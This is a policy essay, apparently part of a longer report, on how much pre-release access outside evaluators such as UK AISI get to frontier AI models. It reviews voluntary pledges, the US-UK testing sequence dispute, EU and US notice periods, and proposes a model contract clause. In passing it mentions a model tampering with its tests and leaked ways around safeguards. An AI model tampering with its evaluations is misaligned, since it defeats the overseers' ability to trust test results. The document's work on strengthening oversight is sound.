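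More people learn about a model at each stage, and some of them leak what they know. The day before the limited launch of GPT-5.6, The Information reported on Altman's staff memo about it. That leak did little harm, but a leaked description of a way around the safeguards could be dangerous if it hasn't been fixed. Evaluators should share such details only with the few people who need them to make the fix, and publish only a general description until the fix has passed a retest.

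Access can also spread beyond the people it was meant for. Twenty companies may have thousands of employees between them, and Anthropic's trouble with the nationality ban shows that a developer may know which account is using a model without knowing enough about the person behind it. The developer can limit the first stage to named people, log their use and cut off shared accounts, but these measures take more preparation than a request two days before launch allows.

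The first users also need to know where to report a fault. Public accounts do not explain how Amazon's findings about Fable 5 reached the government, or how long Anthropic had known of them. Each partner's contract could require the partner to tell the developer and a named evaluator within a day of finding a serious weakness. The evaluator could then use its existing access to start checking the weakness at once.

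## What the access agreements and voluntary commitments promise

An evaluator can insist on ten business days, the final checkpoint and a written reply to its findings only if the developer has agreed to provide them. Since 2023, AI companies have joined seven sets of pledges and agreements that deal with outside testing. In the table, "not public" means the parties announced an agreement without publishing its text.

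| Agreement | Access before release | Days and model version | Who may publish | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley testing statement, November 2023 | Tests "should" take place before and after release | None given | Governments plan to share results with each other | No provision |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Companies consider outside results "as appropriate" | None given | Companies report on themselves | No provision |
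| US institute with Anthropic and OpenAI, August 2024 | Yes, for major new models | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| UK memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, 2025 | General cooperation with UK AISI | None given | No general rule | No legal duty |
| CAISI with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, May 2026 | Yes | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| White House accord, September 2026 | An outside auditor, with no date for access to models | None given | None reported | Voluntary |
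| Paris Call, November 2026 | Outside testing "where appropriate" | None given | Signatories share alerts about serious incidents | None reported |

If any developer has promised a fixed number of days, the promise is in a document that outsiders cannot read.

### Bletchley Park, 2023

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. On the second day, leaders of ten countries and the European Union met ten AI companies. According to the British chair's summary, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the participants acknowledged that outside tests of the most advanced models "should be conducted before and after those models are deployed".

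In this passage, governments accept a growing role in seeing that such tests happen. The companies accept responsibility for testing their own models, but none promises to give anyone else access to them. In its press release, the UK government described the outcome as a move away from leaving responsibility for safety solely with the companies. That fairly described the ambition, but readers could easily mistake it for a promise of access.

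By the following spring, some journalists were treating the chair's statement from Bletchley as a promise by the companies. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reported that four major developers had agreed at Bletchley to open their systems to testing before release. It cited a late April 2024 Politico story that said three of the four had not yet given UK AISI that access. The companies may have promised more in private than the chair put in writing. But they broke no clause of the published statement, so the institute could not cite a breach of it when they didn't provide their models. When Computer Weekly asked the British government whether voluntary commitments were enough, given these problems, the government replied that the agreements just reached in Seoul "speak for themselves".

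Access improved. By 2025 UK AISI was testing unreleased Anthropic models, and in 2026 it reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra before their general release. But testing time remained short, at three to six business days for each of the three Anthropic tests with known dates.

### Seoul, 2024

Sixteen companies joined the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. The commitments are more detailed than the Bletchley statement but leave evaluators in much the same position. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) is an unofficial copy of the text.

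Each company promises to assess the risks of a model before deploying it, and to consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate". A company that invites no evaluators has no outside results to consider, so it can still say it kept this promise. The companies also agree to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing risks, which a company could do by saying that none did. They endorse external red-teaming as good practice but set no deadline for it.

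The firmest clause commits a company not to develop or deploy a model if it cannot keep the model's risks below certain thresholds. An evaluator's findings could matter a great deal here, because a dangerous ability discovered late could put a model over a threshold. But the company sets the thresholds, with advice from governments where it thinks this appropriate, and judges for itself whether a model has crossed one. It may also change its approach later if it explains the change publicly.

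The commitments apply only to "frontier" models, meaning those that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced ones. This fits OpenAI's explanation that it published no system card for GPT-4.1 because it was not a frontier model. Z.ai, the company behind the anonymous Ox Alpha preview, also joined at Seoul, under the name Zhipu.ai, and could argue that Ox Alpha was too small to meet the definition. In both cases the developer decides whether its own model qualifies, probably before any outsider has tested the model and could disagree.

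In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its voluntary commitments by making Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public without a model card and before UK AISI had access. Google told TIME that it was fulfilling its commitments and that outside testers, including UK AISI, had examined the model.

Google had the stronger case on access, because the commitments did not oblige it to let UK AISI in before release, and a test after release is still an outside test. The parliamentarians had a better case on transparency, because the companies agree to report publicly on their models' capabilities and limits. But the text sets no deadline, so it is hard to call a report that arrives weeks late a breach. In any case, nobody had the power to rule on the complaint. The same letter also asked Google to name the outside testers of each new model and give the dates of their tests,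 a request that was more useful for the future.

The commitments open one other route to earlier access. Companies agreed to assess risks "as appropriate, before and during training", and to share information too sensitive to publish with trusted bodies such as their home governments. An institute that learned during training that an unusually capable model was coming could prepare harder tests before its testing window opened. But the commitments do not specify what the institute should be told or when. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) addresses this gap.

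### Agreements with the institutes

The US institute announced its first two access agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. They were to give it access to each company's major new models before and after public release, which is a clearer promise than anything in the Bletchley or Seoul summit texts. But NIST didn't publish the agreements, so outsiders don't know which models count as "major", how early the access starts or what the institute can do if it comes late.

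The US institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart in giving the companies feedback. By the end of 2024, the two had jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release, and neither institute had to wait for the other to finish.

Britain signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025, OpenAI in July and Google DeepMind in December. The memoranda are public and mostly cover the use of AI in public services, science and the economy. They also make UK AISI a partner for sharing technical information and studying security risks, and Google DeepMind offers it access to models for joint research. Such memoranda record the parties' intentions and normally create no legal duties. None of the three gives UK AISI a minimum testing window.

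The terms for testing a particular model are in separate, private contracts. UK AISI's contract with Anthropic probably did not guarantee ten business days, because UK AISI had less time than that in all three dated tests of Anthropic's models. With such a guarantee, Anthropic would have broken the contract each time, or UK AISI would have waived its rights each time without saying so.

CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, again without publishing the texts. Meta, which took part at Bletchley and Seoul, was in neither of the American announcements. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards, which evaluators can't use to check whether the public version's safeguards work. An institute that wants to test both abilities and safeguards therefore needs two versions and time for each.

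There are good reasons to keep parts of these contracts secret, such as the arrangements for protecting an unreleased model, but the number of days of access can be public. An institute could publish its standard contract without the company's name or the security terms. Readers could then compare the promised window with the dates in a system card, and a developer that gave three days under a ten-day contract would have to explain why.

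### The White House accord and its auditors

On 29 September 2026, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. It contained four commitments but no dates. Stan reports that the companies have since agreed on some dates with the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence.

| What each company has promised | Due by |
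|---|---|
| A team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models | End of December 2026 |
| An auditor from outside the company | End of December 2026 |
| A public plan for technical safety controls, with dates | End of December 2026 |
| Minimum company standards for those controls | End of January 2027 |
| A compliance review by independent board members (an aim only) | End of January 2027 |

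An auditor may do different work from an evaluator, such as checking whether a company followed its own procedures without running the model. The dates don't require the auditor to examine a particular model before launch or to finish by a particular day. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December, release a new model in mid-January and keep its pledge even if the auditor never had access to that model.

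The deadline for the minimum standards is a month after the deadline for the auditor, so an auditor who starts on time may at first have no agreed standards to check the company against. The auditor could use January to arrange contracts, security clearances and software, which would save time once a model is ready, but the companies haven't committed to this.

Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing". In early November, ABC News reported that his administration had not explained how it would monitor whether they followed the accord. The task force had announced on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times. These reports could help an evaluator decide what to test for in the next model, but they don't give the evaluator access to it.

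### The Paris Call

Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed French President Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, the pledge includes outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but no deadlines or common limits on risk.

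"Where appropriate" puts evaluators in about the same position as "as appropriate" did in Seoul two and a half years earlier. The alerts could be more useful, because if one evaluator finds that a model tampers with its tests, others could check for the same behaviour on their first day instead of discovering it on their last. But Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign, so the American institute and two of the largest developers do not have to take part.

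### Washington asks to go first

The weakness of these arrangements showed in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the American government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), drawing on a Politico report of 24 September, attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

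A senior American official gave two reasons: the companies are American, and the White House wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before partners received the models. The official also called this "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

If so, few people outside government had noticed. UK AISI published results on Claude Mythos Preview in April and on GPT-5.6 in July, and *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that it also tested GPT-6 Astra in the week of its launch. The policy could still be genuine if American testers had gone first each time and finished early enough for UK AISI to follow. The published dates are too sparse to check this, and they can't show whether UK AISI had only "limited" time with Astra because it was waiting for the Americans.

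The request may explain why Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI at the start of September. Anthropic said in its launch announcement that the model was available only to some American organisations and that the company was working with the government to widen access. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, writes that a White House order led Anthropic to restrict the model. Stan, following Politico, calls it a request and writes only that Anthropic appeared to have agreed. ITPro noted fears of a "protectionist" trend among American developers, but if Butcher is right, the protectionism came from the White House.

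The security argument has some force for a model that is very good at finding software flaws, because it is safer if fewer people have the model before those flaws are fixed. But a government institute with named staff lists and code names for each test is a much smaller risk than a customer. Claude Fable 5.1, which according to Anthropic is the same model with stricter safeguards, was generally available from the first day, so anyone at UK AISI could use it like any other customer. But the institute lost the chance to test the model before launch and to study the version with relaxed safeguards, from which it would have learned the most about dangerous abilities.

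The argument is even weaker for Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the models that Kelly links to the request. They had gone on sale two days before Politico's story appeared, so by then the British institute could no longer have tested them before release, whatever the Americans decided.

Both governments could cite the earlier pledges in support. At Bletchley, each government accepted a role in the testing of models "developed within their countries", and the Seoul commitments define a company's home government as that of the country where it is headquartered, which for OpenAI and Anthropic is the United States. But the Bletchley statement also provides for governments to work together on these tests, and it leaves other governments responsible for protecting their citizens from models used in their countries. Neither text gives the home government the right to test first or to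 make others wait.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had backed down. According to Butcher, the reversal followed private lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, and restored UK AISI's access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The September reports had mentioned only Anthropic and OpenAI, so the original restriction may have been wider than reported.

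The Straits Times describes the change as allowing developers to give Britain early access without getting into trouble with the administration. Developers may now share their models but are not obliged to. Neither account specifies how many days UK AISI will get, or whether American testers still go first. The administration could also renew the request before the next launch, and a developer would be unlikely to refuse. It had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June, and by July *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) described it as dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

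### What testing in sequence does to the second institute

When two institutes test one after the other, the second depends on the first finishing on time. If a model is ready for testing on a Monday morning and the developer needs all findings by Friday evening of the following week, the two institutes have ten business days between them.

| Arrangement | US institute | UK institute |
|---|---|---|
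| Both start on the first day | 10 business days | 10 business days |
| US starts three days ahead, then both test | 10 | 7 |
| US tests for five days, then a day for the handover | 5 | 4 |
| The same, but US testing runs three days over | 8 | 1 |
| US testing lasts until the deadline | 10 | 0 |

Five days for the first institute is realistic, since CAISI had about a week with both Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The day for the handover lets someone in Washington confirm that testing is over and lets the developer open the British accounts.

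The developer will be tempted to take any overrun out of UK AISI's four days. Those days are the easiest part of the schedule to cut, because customers are waiting for the launch and another government wants its own tests finished. UK AISI might not learn of the overrun until the morning it expected to start.

Testing in sequence has the advantage that each institute can use the developer's full capacity. In the earlier example, one pass took five days at full capacity, or ten days when two evaluators shared it equally. Institutes that test together over the two weeks have about eleven and a half days of machine time, including the weekend, so both can finish a pass. In sequence, the American institute can finish a pass in the first week and the weekend after it. The British institute starts on the second Tuesday and has only about three and a half days until Friday evening, with no weekend,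 so it can complete roughly 70% of a pass.

The loss is greater for work that depends on people, because red-teamers and the staff who read transcripts can't make up for four missing days by sending more requests at once. Four days is also less than UK AISI needs for even its lightest automated tests, so it would have to run fewer of them or check them less carefully.

Going second could help UK AISI if the first institute shared its results. It could skip tests that had already given a clear answer, try to break the fixes the developer had made since then, and test a version closer to the one the public would get. At Bletchley, governments planned to share test results with countries where a model would be used. Without shared results, the second institute has to repeat the first one's work in less time. And if the developer has changed the model between the two tests, nobody can tell whether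 a different result comes from that change or from differences in how the institutes tested.

The arrangement in the second row of the table would address most of Washington's stated concern with only a modest drawback. American testers would get the model three days early and could warn the agencies most at risk. UK AISI would then start on a fixed date, even if the American testers had not finished. The date has to be fixed because a condition such as "when US systems are secure" could take months to meet. Agencies may need far longer to repair their software than an institute needs to test a model. If the White House insists on that condition, a developer that wants both governments' findings would have to postpone the launch.

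### Who runs the American institute

CAISSI, which wanted to go first, was also losing some of its independence. On 12 October, the day after the Telegraph's report, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. According to the same report, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited the two men about six months earlier to manage the centre jointly.

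In November two former officials told the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, that the administration had recently asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics worried that the White House might politicise decisions on matters as serious as biological weapons, or that someone might alter or tone down the centre's findings to please the AI industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring CAISSI more attention and perhaps more money.

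CAISSI is small, and the president's support might help it test more models. OpenAI had already urged policymakers to give it more funding and backing. But CAISSI had little protection from political pressure. A director appointed in April lost the job within days, and a successor resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has been filling in since.

There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a CAISI finding, but such evidence would be hard to find because the centre has stopped publishing its reports on particular systems. In 2024, the two institutes published joint reports in which readers could see what each had contributed.

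The new reporting line could also affect the testing schedule. Cairncross heads the office that asked developers to keep their models from UK AISI until American tests were complete. Under the October plan, senior people from the centre that runs those tests would answer partly to him. If Washington renewed its request, his office could influence how long American testing took, and therefore how long UK AISI had to wait. UK AISI would have no means of telling whether a delay was due to a difficult test, a shortage of staff or a wish to keep the model in American hands.

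A developer can partly protect itself and UK AISI by asking CAISSI for two dates in writing before testing begins, one for its first findings and one for the end of its work. If the second date passes without an explanation, UK AISI can at least cite the written dates when it asks for access. The developer should also avoid telling the public that the American government found no problems when it knows only that CAISSI hasn't reported any.

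## Setting a minimum notice period

The published voluntary agreements don't specify a number of days, so an evaluator that wants one has to look to regulation or negotiate its own. In 2023, Toby Shevlane and colleagues suggested that industry standards or regulation "could require a minimum duration for pre-deployment evaluation". That duration could include the time outsiders have with a model. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) later quoted the passage in a review of AI accountability.

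Two official texts now specify a period in days. The EU's Code of Practice specifies "at least 20 business days". *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, specifies "up to 30 days". The table compares them with other rules that affect outside testing.

| Rule | Days | Floor or ceiling | Start and end of the count | Legal force | Exemptions |
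|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | 20 business days | Floor, given as an example | Neither defined, but tests must precede sale in the EU | Voluntary way to meet binding duties | "Similarly safe" models; no qualified evaluator found |
| AEF-1 evaluators' standard, 2025 | No known figure | Neither | None known | Voluntary | None known |
| US executive order, June 2026 | 30 days | Ceiling | From government access to planned release to "other trusted partners" | Voluntary | Models below a classified threshold |
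| White House framework, August 2026 | Not public | Not public | Not public | Voluntary | Not public |
| California's SB 53 | None | Neither | No testing period; report due by deployment | Binding | Models below 10²⁶ operations |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | None | Neither | No testing period | Binding | Models outside each law's definition |

### Floors and ceilings

The European and American figures are almost the same length, but they have opposite effects because one is a minimum and the other a maximum. Twenty business days take four weeks, and 30 calendar days contain 20 to 22 business days if there are no public holidays.

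| Access before release | "Up to 30 days" | "At least 20 business days" |
|---|---|---|
| None | Within the limit | Too short |
| 3 business days | Within the limit | Too short |
| 20 business days (28 calendar days) | Within the limit | Long enough |
| 30 business days (42 calendar days) | Over the limit | Long enough |

An "up to 30 days" rule would have allowed UK AISI's three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, but it would also have allowed no days at all. A maximum protects the developer by limiting how long officials can ask it to wait. Evaluators can't book staff based on a maximum, because they know only the date by which their access must end.

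A maximum may still influence schedules. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, advises developers to consider whether their release timelines should allow for up to 30 days of government access. If most companies planned for the full period, 30 days could become the custom, although a company that planned for only three days would also comply with the order.

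### Europe's 20 business days

The European figure is in Appendix 3.4 of the code's safety chapter. The appendix requires developers to give their evaluation teams enough time to design or adapt tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results. How much time is enough depends on the risk and the testing method. The AI Office text gives the example that "at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks" and most ways of testing for them. Systemic risks are the large-scale dangers the code covers, including weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Under Appendix 3.5, developers have the same duty to independent external evaluators.

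The words "for example" and "most" make this weaker than a strict minimum, because a developer could argue that its case is an exception. But companies that sign the code must keep a record of their key decisions about risk assessment, and the AI Office can ask to see it. A developer that gave evaluators three days would therefore need a reason it was willing to show a regulator, which no American rule in the table requires.

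CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as voluntary guidance on meeting the binding duties of the EU's AI Act. A company may comply in another way, and following the code doesn't conclusively prove compliance. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the code in 2025, while Meta refused. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers that breach the Act up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer would be fined for failing in the underlying duty under the Act, and a short testing window would be evidence of that failure.

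The Commission can also test models itself. The Future of Life Institute (2026) welcomed draft rules that would let the Commission's evaluators see a model's weights, inspect the computers that run it and get every level of access that the developer's own employees have. Few external evaluators have ever had this much access. But this power belongs to the regulator and gives other evaluators no extra time before a launch.

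The code also doesn't specify when the 20 days start or end. The listed work runs from designing tests to analysing results, so the period resembles a testing window, but a developer might start counting when an evaluator begins writing tests, weeks before the evaluator can run the model. The end is a little clearer, because the results must be ready for the safety report that the AI Office receives before the model goes on the EU market. The code doesn't set aside any days between the results and the launch for fixing problems the evaluators find.

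Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Monday 29 September 2025. A minimum notice period of twenty business days would have set a deadline of Monday 1 September on a British calendar. UK AISI got its early snapshot on 22 September, three weeks after that deadline. On an American calendar, the deadline would have been Friday 29 August because 1 September was Labor Day, so a contract should specify whose public holidays count.

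Even access on 1 September would have left Anthropic no time to act on the findings. If it had wanted five business days for fixes after a full testing window, it would have had to provide access on Friday 22 August. (The British and American calendars agree on that date, since each has one public holiday in the period.)

Readers can now compare any reported window with an official benchmark, but this calculation does not prove that Anthropic broke the code. The figure is an example, and Anthropic might have claimed an exemption for some risks. The Commission also had no power to fine developers of such models until the following summer.

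### The exemption for "similarly safe" models

A developer that follows the code can skip external evaluation when a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The exemption applies to each risk separately, so a model might need no outside tests for biological weapons but still need them for hacking.

To use it, the developer must foresee no materially different way the new model could cause the harm. The new model must also score no higher than the reference model on quick tests of general and dangerous abilities, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk. The developer must know of no other difference, for example in the safeguards, that would make the new model more dangerous, and must leave a margin of safety for measurement errors.

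This exemption is a sensible way to save evaluators' time. If a company releases a cheaper, weaker version of a model that outsiders have tested thoroughly, another four weeks of testing would probably reveal little. But the developer decides whether the models are similar, using its own quick tests. METR described GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as a low-risk, incremental improvement, roughly the kind of model the exemption is for, but it reached that judgement by testing the model for eight business days.

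The choice of reference model creates another gap. A reference model must either have gone through the full risk assessment or have been on the market before the code was published in July 2025. GPT-4.1 meets the second condition, so OpenAI could use it as a reference unless there were reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable. Yet no external evaluator is known to have had access to it before release. The gap matters less each year because new flagship models easily outscore those of early 2025, but it could still cover small, cheap models, including ones whose safeguards no outsider has examined.

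The code does seem to prevent small capability gains from adding up without a full assessment. Otherwise, a developer could release ten models in a row, each slightly more capable than the last, and call each one similar to its predecessor. An exempt model has skipped part of the full assessment, so it apparently can't serve as the next reference. Each new model has to be compared with one that completed the process or predates the code.

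If a reference model loses its status, for instance because someone discovers a serious danger in it, the developer has six months to find another reference model or do the assessment it skipped. Six months is a long time in this industry. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 only 73 days after Claude Opus 4.5. At that pace, a developer would replace the exempt model twice before the deadline.

The code also exempts developers that cannot find a qualified evaluator. While the code was being drafted, the Berlin think tank interface recommended requiring outside assessment by default and excusing a developer only if a four-week search found nobody suitable. The final text is similar and gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of an adequate search. A developer that finds nobody must account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. If a developer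 started looking only when the model was ready, the search and the test would together take 40 business days, so it should advertise much earlier.

### The American 30 days

The executive order asks federal departments to design a voluntary framework. Developers who join could give the government access to their most capable models "for a period of up to 30 days" before a planned release to "other trusted partners". The order rules out any mandatory licence or preclearance and creates no right enforceable in court. A developer can stay out of the framework, or join it and provide a single day of access.

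The order's end point for the notice period is better than its length. The period ends when the first trusted partners are due to get the model, which may be weeks before general release. The end point would be better still if the order did not refer to the developer's *plans*, because a developer that brought its launch forward by two weeks could say that the original plan had allowed for 30 days.

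The start of the 30 days depends on a government decision. The period applies only to a "covered frontier model", and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify by comparing their cyber abilities with a classified threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) notes that the order does not publicly define the term. The order also sets no deadline for the decision. If a developer asked 30 days before its launch and the agency took two weeks to answer, 16 days would remain. The order allows developers to avoid this by asking while the model is still in development.

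The order gives this access only to the federal government. It does not mention independent evaluators such as METR, or foreign ones such as UK AISI. Even CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, has no guaranteed part in the tests, since the order has the Treasury and two security agencies design the framework in consultation with Commerce. The Federation of American Scientists proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to check the government's assessments. It accepts that this would take more time, which would have to come out of the same 30 days unless the limit were raised.

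A rejected draft from May reportedly specified 90 days. The lobbying firm BGR (2026) counts the change as one of two notable differences between the draft and the signed order. The law firm Pillsbury writes that the 30-day figure attracted attention because of reports about the earlier versions. According to The Daily Signal's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, the president reportedly changed his mind after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology industry leaders.

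According to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, the departments had until 1 August to design the framework. They finished it that month, but the administration still had not published it in September. It may contain a minimum period, a start date or a role for CAISSI, but evaluators cannot rely on any of these until the text is public.

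The ceiling also does not reliably protect developers. When the order was only weeks old, the White House asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 after about a month of government previews, and nothing in the order prevented that request.

### Rules without a number

California's SB 53 requires large developers to report the extent to which outside evaluators took part in assessing a new frontier model. A developer that used none need only say so. The law gives evaluators no right to test the model and sets no minimum testing period. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take the same general approach of having developers publish safety information without prescribing a testing period.

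These laws could help without setting a minimum notice period. If the California report had to state when evaluators first had working access, when their findings were due, and when people outside the company first used the model, readers would no longer have to piece together testing windows from scattered passages in system cards.

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, has also written a standard, AEF-1, that sets minimum conditions for independent tests. According to Charnock and colleagues, these include "sufficient technical access" to assess whatever the evaluator is testing.

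A requirement for "sufficient" time can suit any model, but an evaluator may find it hard to insist on. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1 cannot stop developers from using future access as leverage over evaluators. If the same minimum number of days applied to everyone, an evaluator could cite it instead of risking its next invitation by calling four days insufficient.

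### How much delay a fixed period causes

The most obvious objection to a fixed notice period is that it would delay releases. For scale, Claude Opus 4.6 was released 73 days after Claude Opus 4.5.

| Notice period | Share of the 73 days | Access to Claude Opus 4.6 due by |
|---|---|---|
| 20 business days (28 calendar days) | 38% | 8 January 2026 |
| 30 days | 41% | 6 January 2026 |
| 90 days | 123% | 7 November 2025 |

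A 90-day period would have required Anthropic to hand over Claude Opus 4.6 before it released Claude Opus 4.5, when it could hardly have had a version worth testing. This is a good argument against making every model wait 90 days, regardless of what Sacks and the others told the president.

The case against 30 days is weaker than the 41% suggests. If every launch moves back by 30 days, launches are still 73 days apart, so the gap between them does not grow by 41%. Customers do have to wait 30 more days for each new model and use the old one in the meantime. That is a real drawback, particularly for people who would use the new model to find and fix security flaws.

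The wait is also shorter if testing overlaps with work the developer has to do anyway. Anthropic's staff, for example, used Claude Mythos Preview for 30 business days before the company announced it. A developer that uses a nearly finished model internally for a month can give evaluators access during that month, which delays the release only if the developer would otherwise have released the model sooner.

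A minimum notice period would also strain evaluators. Suppose three developers each release a major model every 73 days and give the same evaluator 30 days with each one. The evaluator then has 90 days of testing to do every 73 days, so it needs a second team for part of the time or has to turn down some of the models. The European period would require 84 days, which is still too many. A government that imposes a minimum should therefore expect to pay for more evaluators, or the extra days will go unused.

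### Leaks, changing models and staff time

Giving evaluators more access creates more opportunities for secrets to leak. Charnock and colleagues warn that an evaluator might reveal a way around the safeguards, use a version without safeguards for an attack, or carry knowledge from one company to a competitor. They recommend giving access through an interface so that the weights never leave the developer's computers, using accounts that expire automatically, and limiting each evaluator to the information they need.

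Most of these risks depend on how many people have access and how much of the model they can access. Giving the same ten people the same access for four weeks instead of one adds some risk, but much less than doubling the number of people or letting them copy the weights would. A developer worried about leaks can reduce the risk more by limiting the number of evaluators and their level of access than by setting a short deadline.

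A harder problem is that developers keep changing the model before release. Charnock and colleagues concede that after 20 business days the evaluators' version may no longer resemble the released one. A developer that must provide access a month before launch will often provide an unfinished model. Evaluators can still use the early days for setup and elicitation, but the schedule has to reserve some days for the final version. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies also update their systems after an assessment without giving the evaluators access again.

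Longer tests also take up the developer's staff time, though a standard contract and a single coordinator reduce the work. Charnock and colleagues also argue that the benefits may well outweigh the burden, since companies often choose to have outside assessments that no law requires. This argument is convincing for outside testing in general but less so for 20 business days, because most of the tests companies choose to allow are much shorter.

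### One period for every model

Developers may also object that no single notice period suits all models. The Frontier Model Forum favours assessments that are "fit-for-purpose", and Charnock and colleagues similarly recommend basic access for minor updates and much deeper access for models far more capable than their predecessors.

Under a minimum notice period, evaluators and developers can still agree on more time for a dangerous model, and an exemption can allow less for a minor update. It is harder to settle who decides which models need less time. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) observes that companies already control the terms of outside tests. If a company also chooses how long each test lasts, it will be under the most pressure to shorten testing just before an important launch, when a mistake would matter most.

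### Competitors outside the rule

The strongest objection is that waiting could put a developer at a competitive disadvantage. If one developer waits 20 business days and its rival waits three, the rival has almost three and a half extra weeks to win customers. Meta has not signed the EU code, and a private contract between OpenAI and METR would not slow down Google. A developer might reasonably prefer a rule that applied to all developers.

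The EU AI Act partly provides a minimum notice period, because its duties apply to any company that sells a sufficiently powerful model in the EU, wherever it is based. Meta may refuse to sign the Act's code of practice, but it must still show that it evaluates its models properly. However, only the code specifies a length of time, so companies that don't sign it can argue for a different one.

Developers could also adopt the same clause together. Each could sign its own contract with a set of evaluators, to take effect once the others had signed. Some companies will always stay out, but it would be a mistake to let signatories shorten their testing whenever one of those companies releases a model. Anthropic and OpenAI twice released major models within two days of each other in September 2026, so an exception for rival launches would apply to almost every release.

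A developer that gives evaluators more time than its competitors do can publish a result that customers and regulators have more reason to believe. It is also less likely to have to withdraw a model after launch, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5. These advantages probably don't make up for a month's lost sales of a leading model, but they may justify losing a week or two.

### A model clause

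The clause below is for a contract between a developer and an external evaluator. It uses the European 20 business days as the testing window and adds five for the developer to respond. The total of 25 business days equals 35 calendar days, or 48% of the gap between the two Claude Opus models. If the parties cannot agree on 25 days, they can change the numbers and keep the rest of the clause.

> (1) The testing window begins on the first business day on which the Evaluator can run at least 20 attempts at once on a candidate for release. Business days on which the Developer's systems keep the Evaluator below that number do not count. (2) The testing window lasts at least 20 business days, after which the Evaluator's findings are due. The Developer then takes at least five business days to answer the findings in writing before first outside use, which is the moment when anyone other than the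 Developer and people testing on its behalf can use the Model for their own purposes, under any name, price or label. Public holidays are those of the place where the Evaluator's testing staff work. (3) The Developer fixes the release version at least ten business days before the findings are due. If it later changes the weights, tools, safeguards or computing per answer, it tells the Evaluator within one business day and then gives the Evaluator at least five business days with the changed version before first outside use. The Evaluator may waive some of these days in writing. (4) The testing window may be ten business days if the Evaluator agrees in writing that the Model is no more dangerous than one it has already tested in full. (5) The Developer may open the Model early only to prevent serious and imminent harm that no released model can prevent. A competitor's launch does not qualify.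 The Developer first gives the Evaluator its reasons in writing and limits access to named users who need the Model for that purpose. The Evaluator keeps its full testing window before anyone else gets access. (6) Either party may publish the dates of access, the versions tested and the tests left unfinished. The Developer has five business days to ask the Evaluator to remove details that would help an attacker or reveal a trade secret, but the Developer may not remove the dates or change the conclusions. If the Developer opens the Model early, the Evaluator may say so publicly at once. (7) Neither payment nor future access depends on the findings.

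Under this clause, UK AISI would have had Claude Sonnet 4.5 from Friday 22 August 2025 instead of Monday 22 September.

In the earlier example, a complete pass took five days with twenty simultaneous attempts, so the evaluator gets five business days after a late change. If a fix for a safeguard keeps failing, there may be several of these periods in a row. The developer can avoid most of them by finalizing the release version on time.

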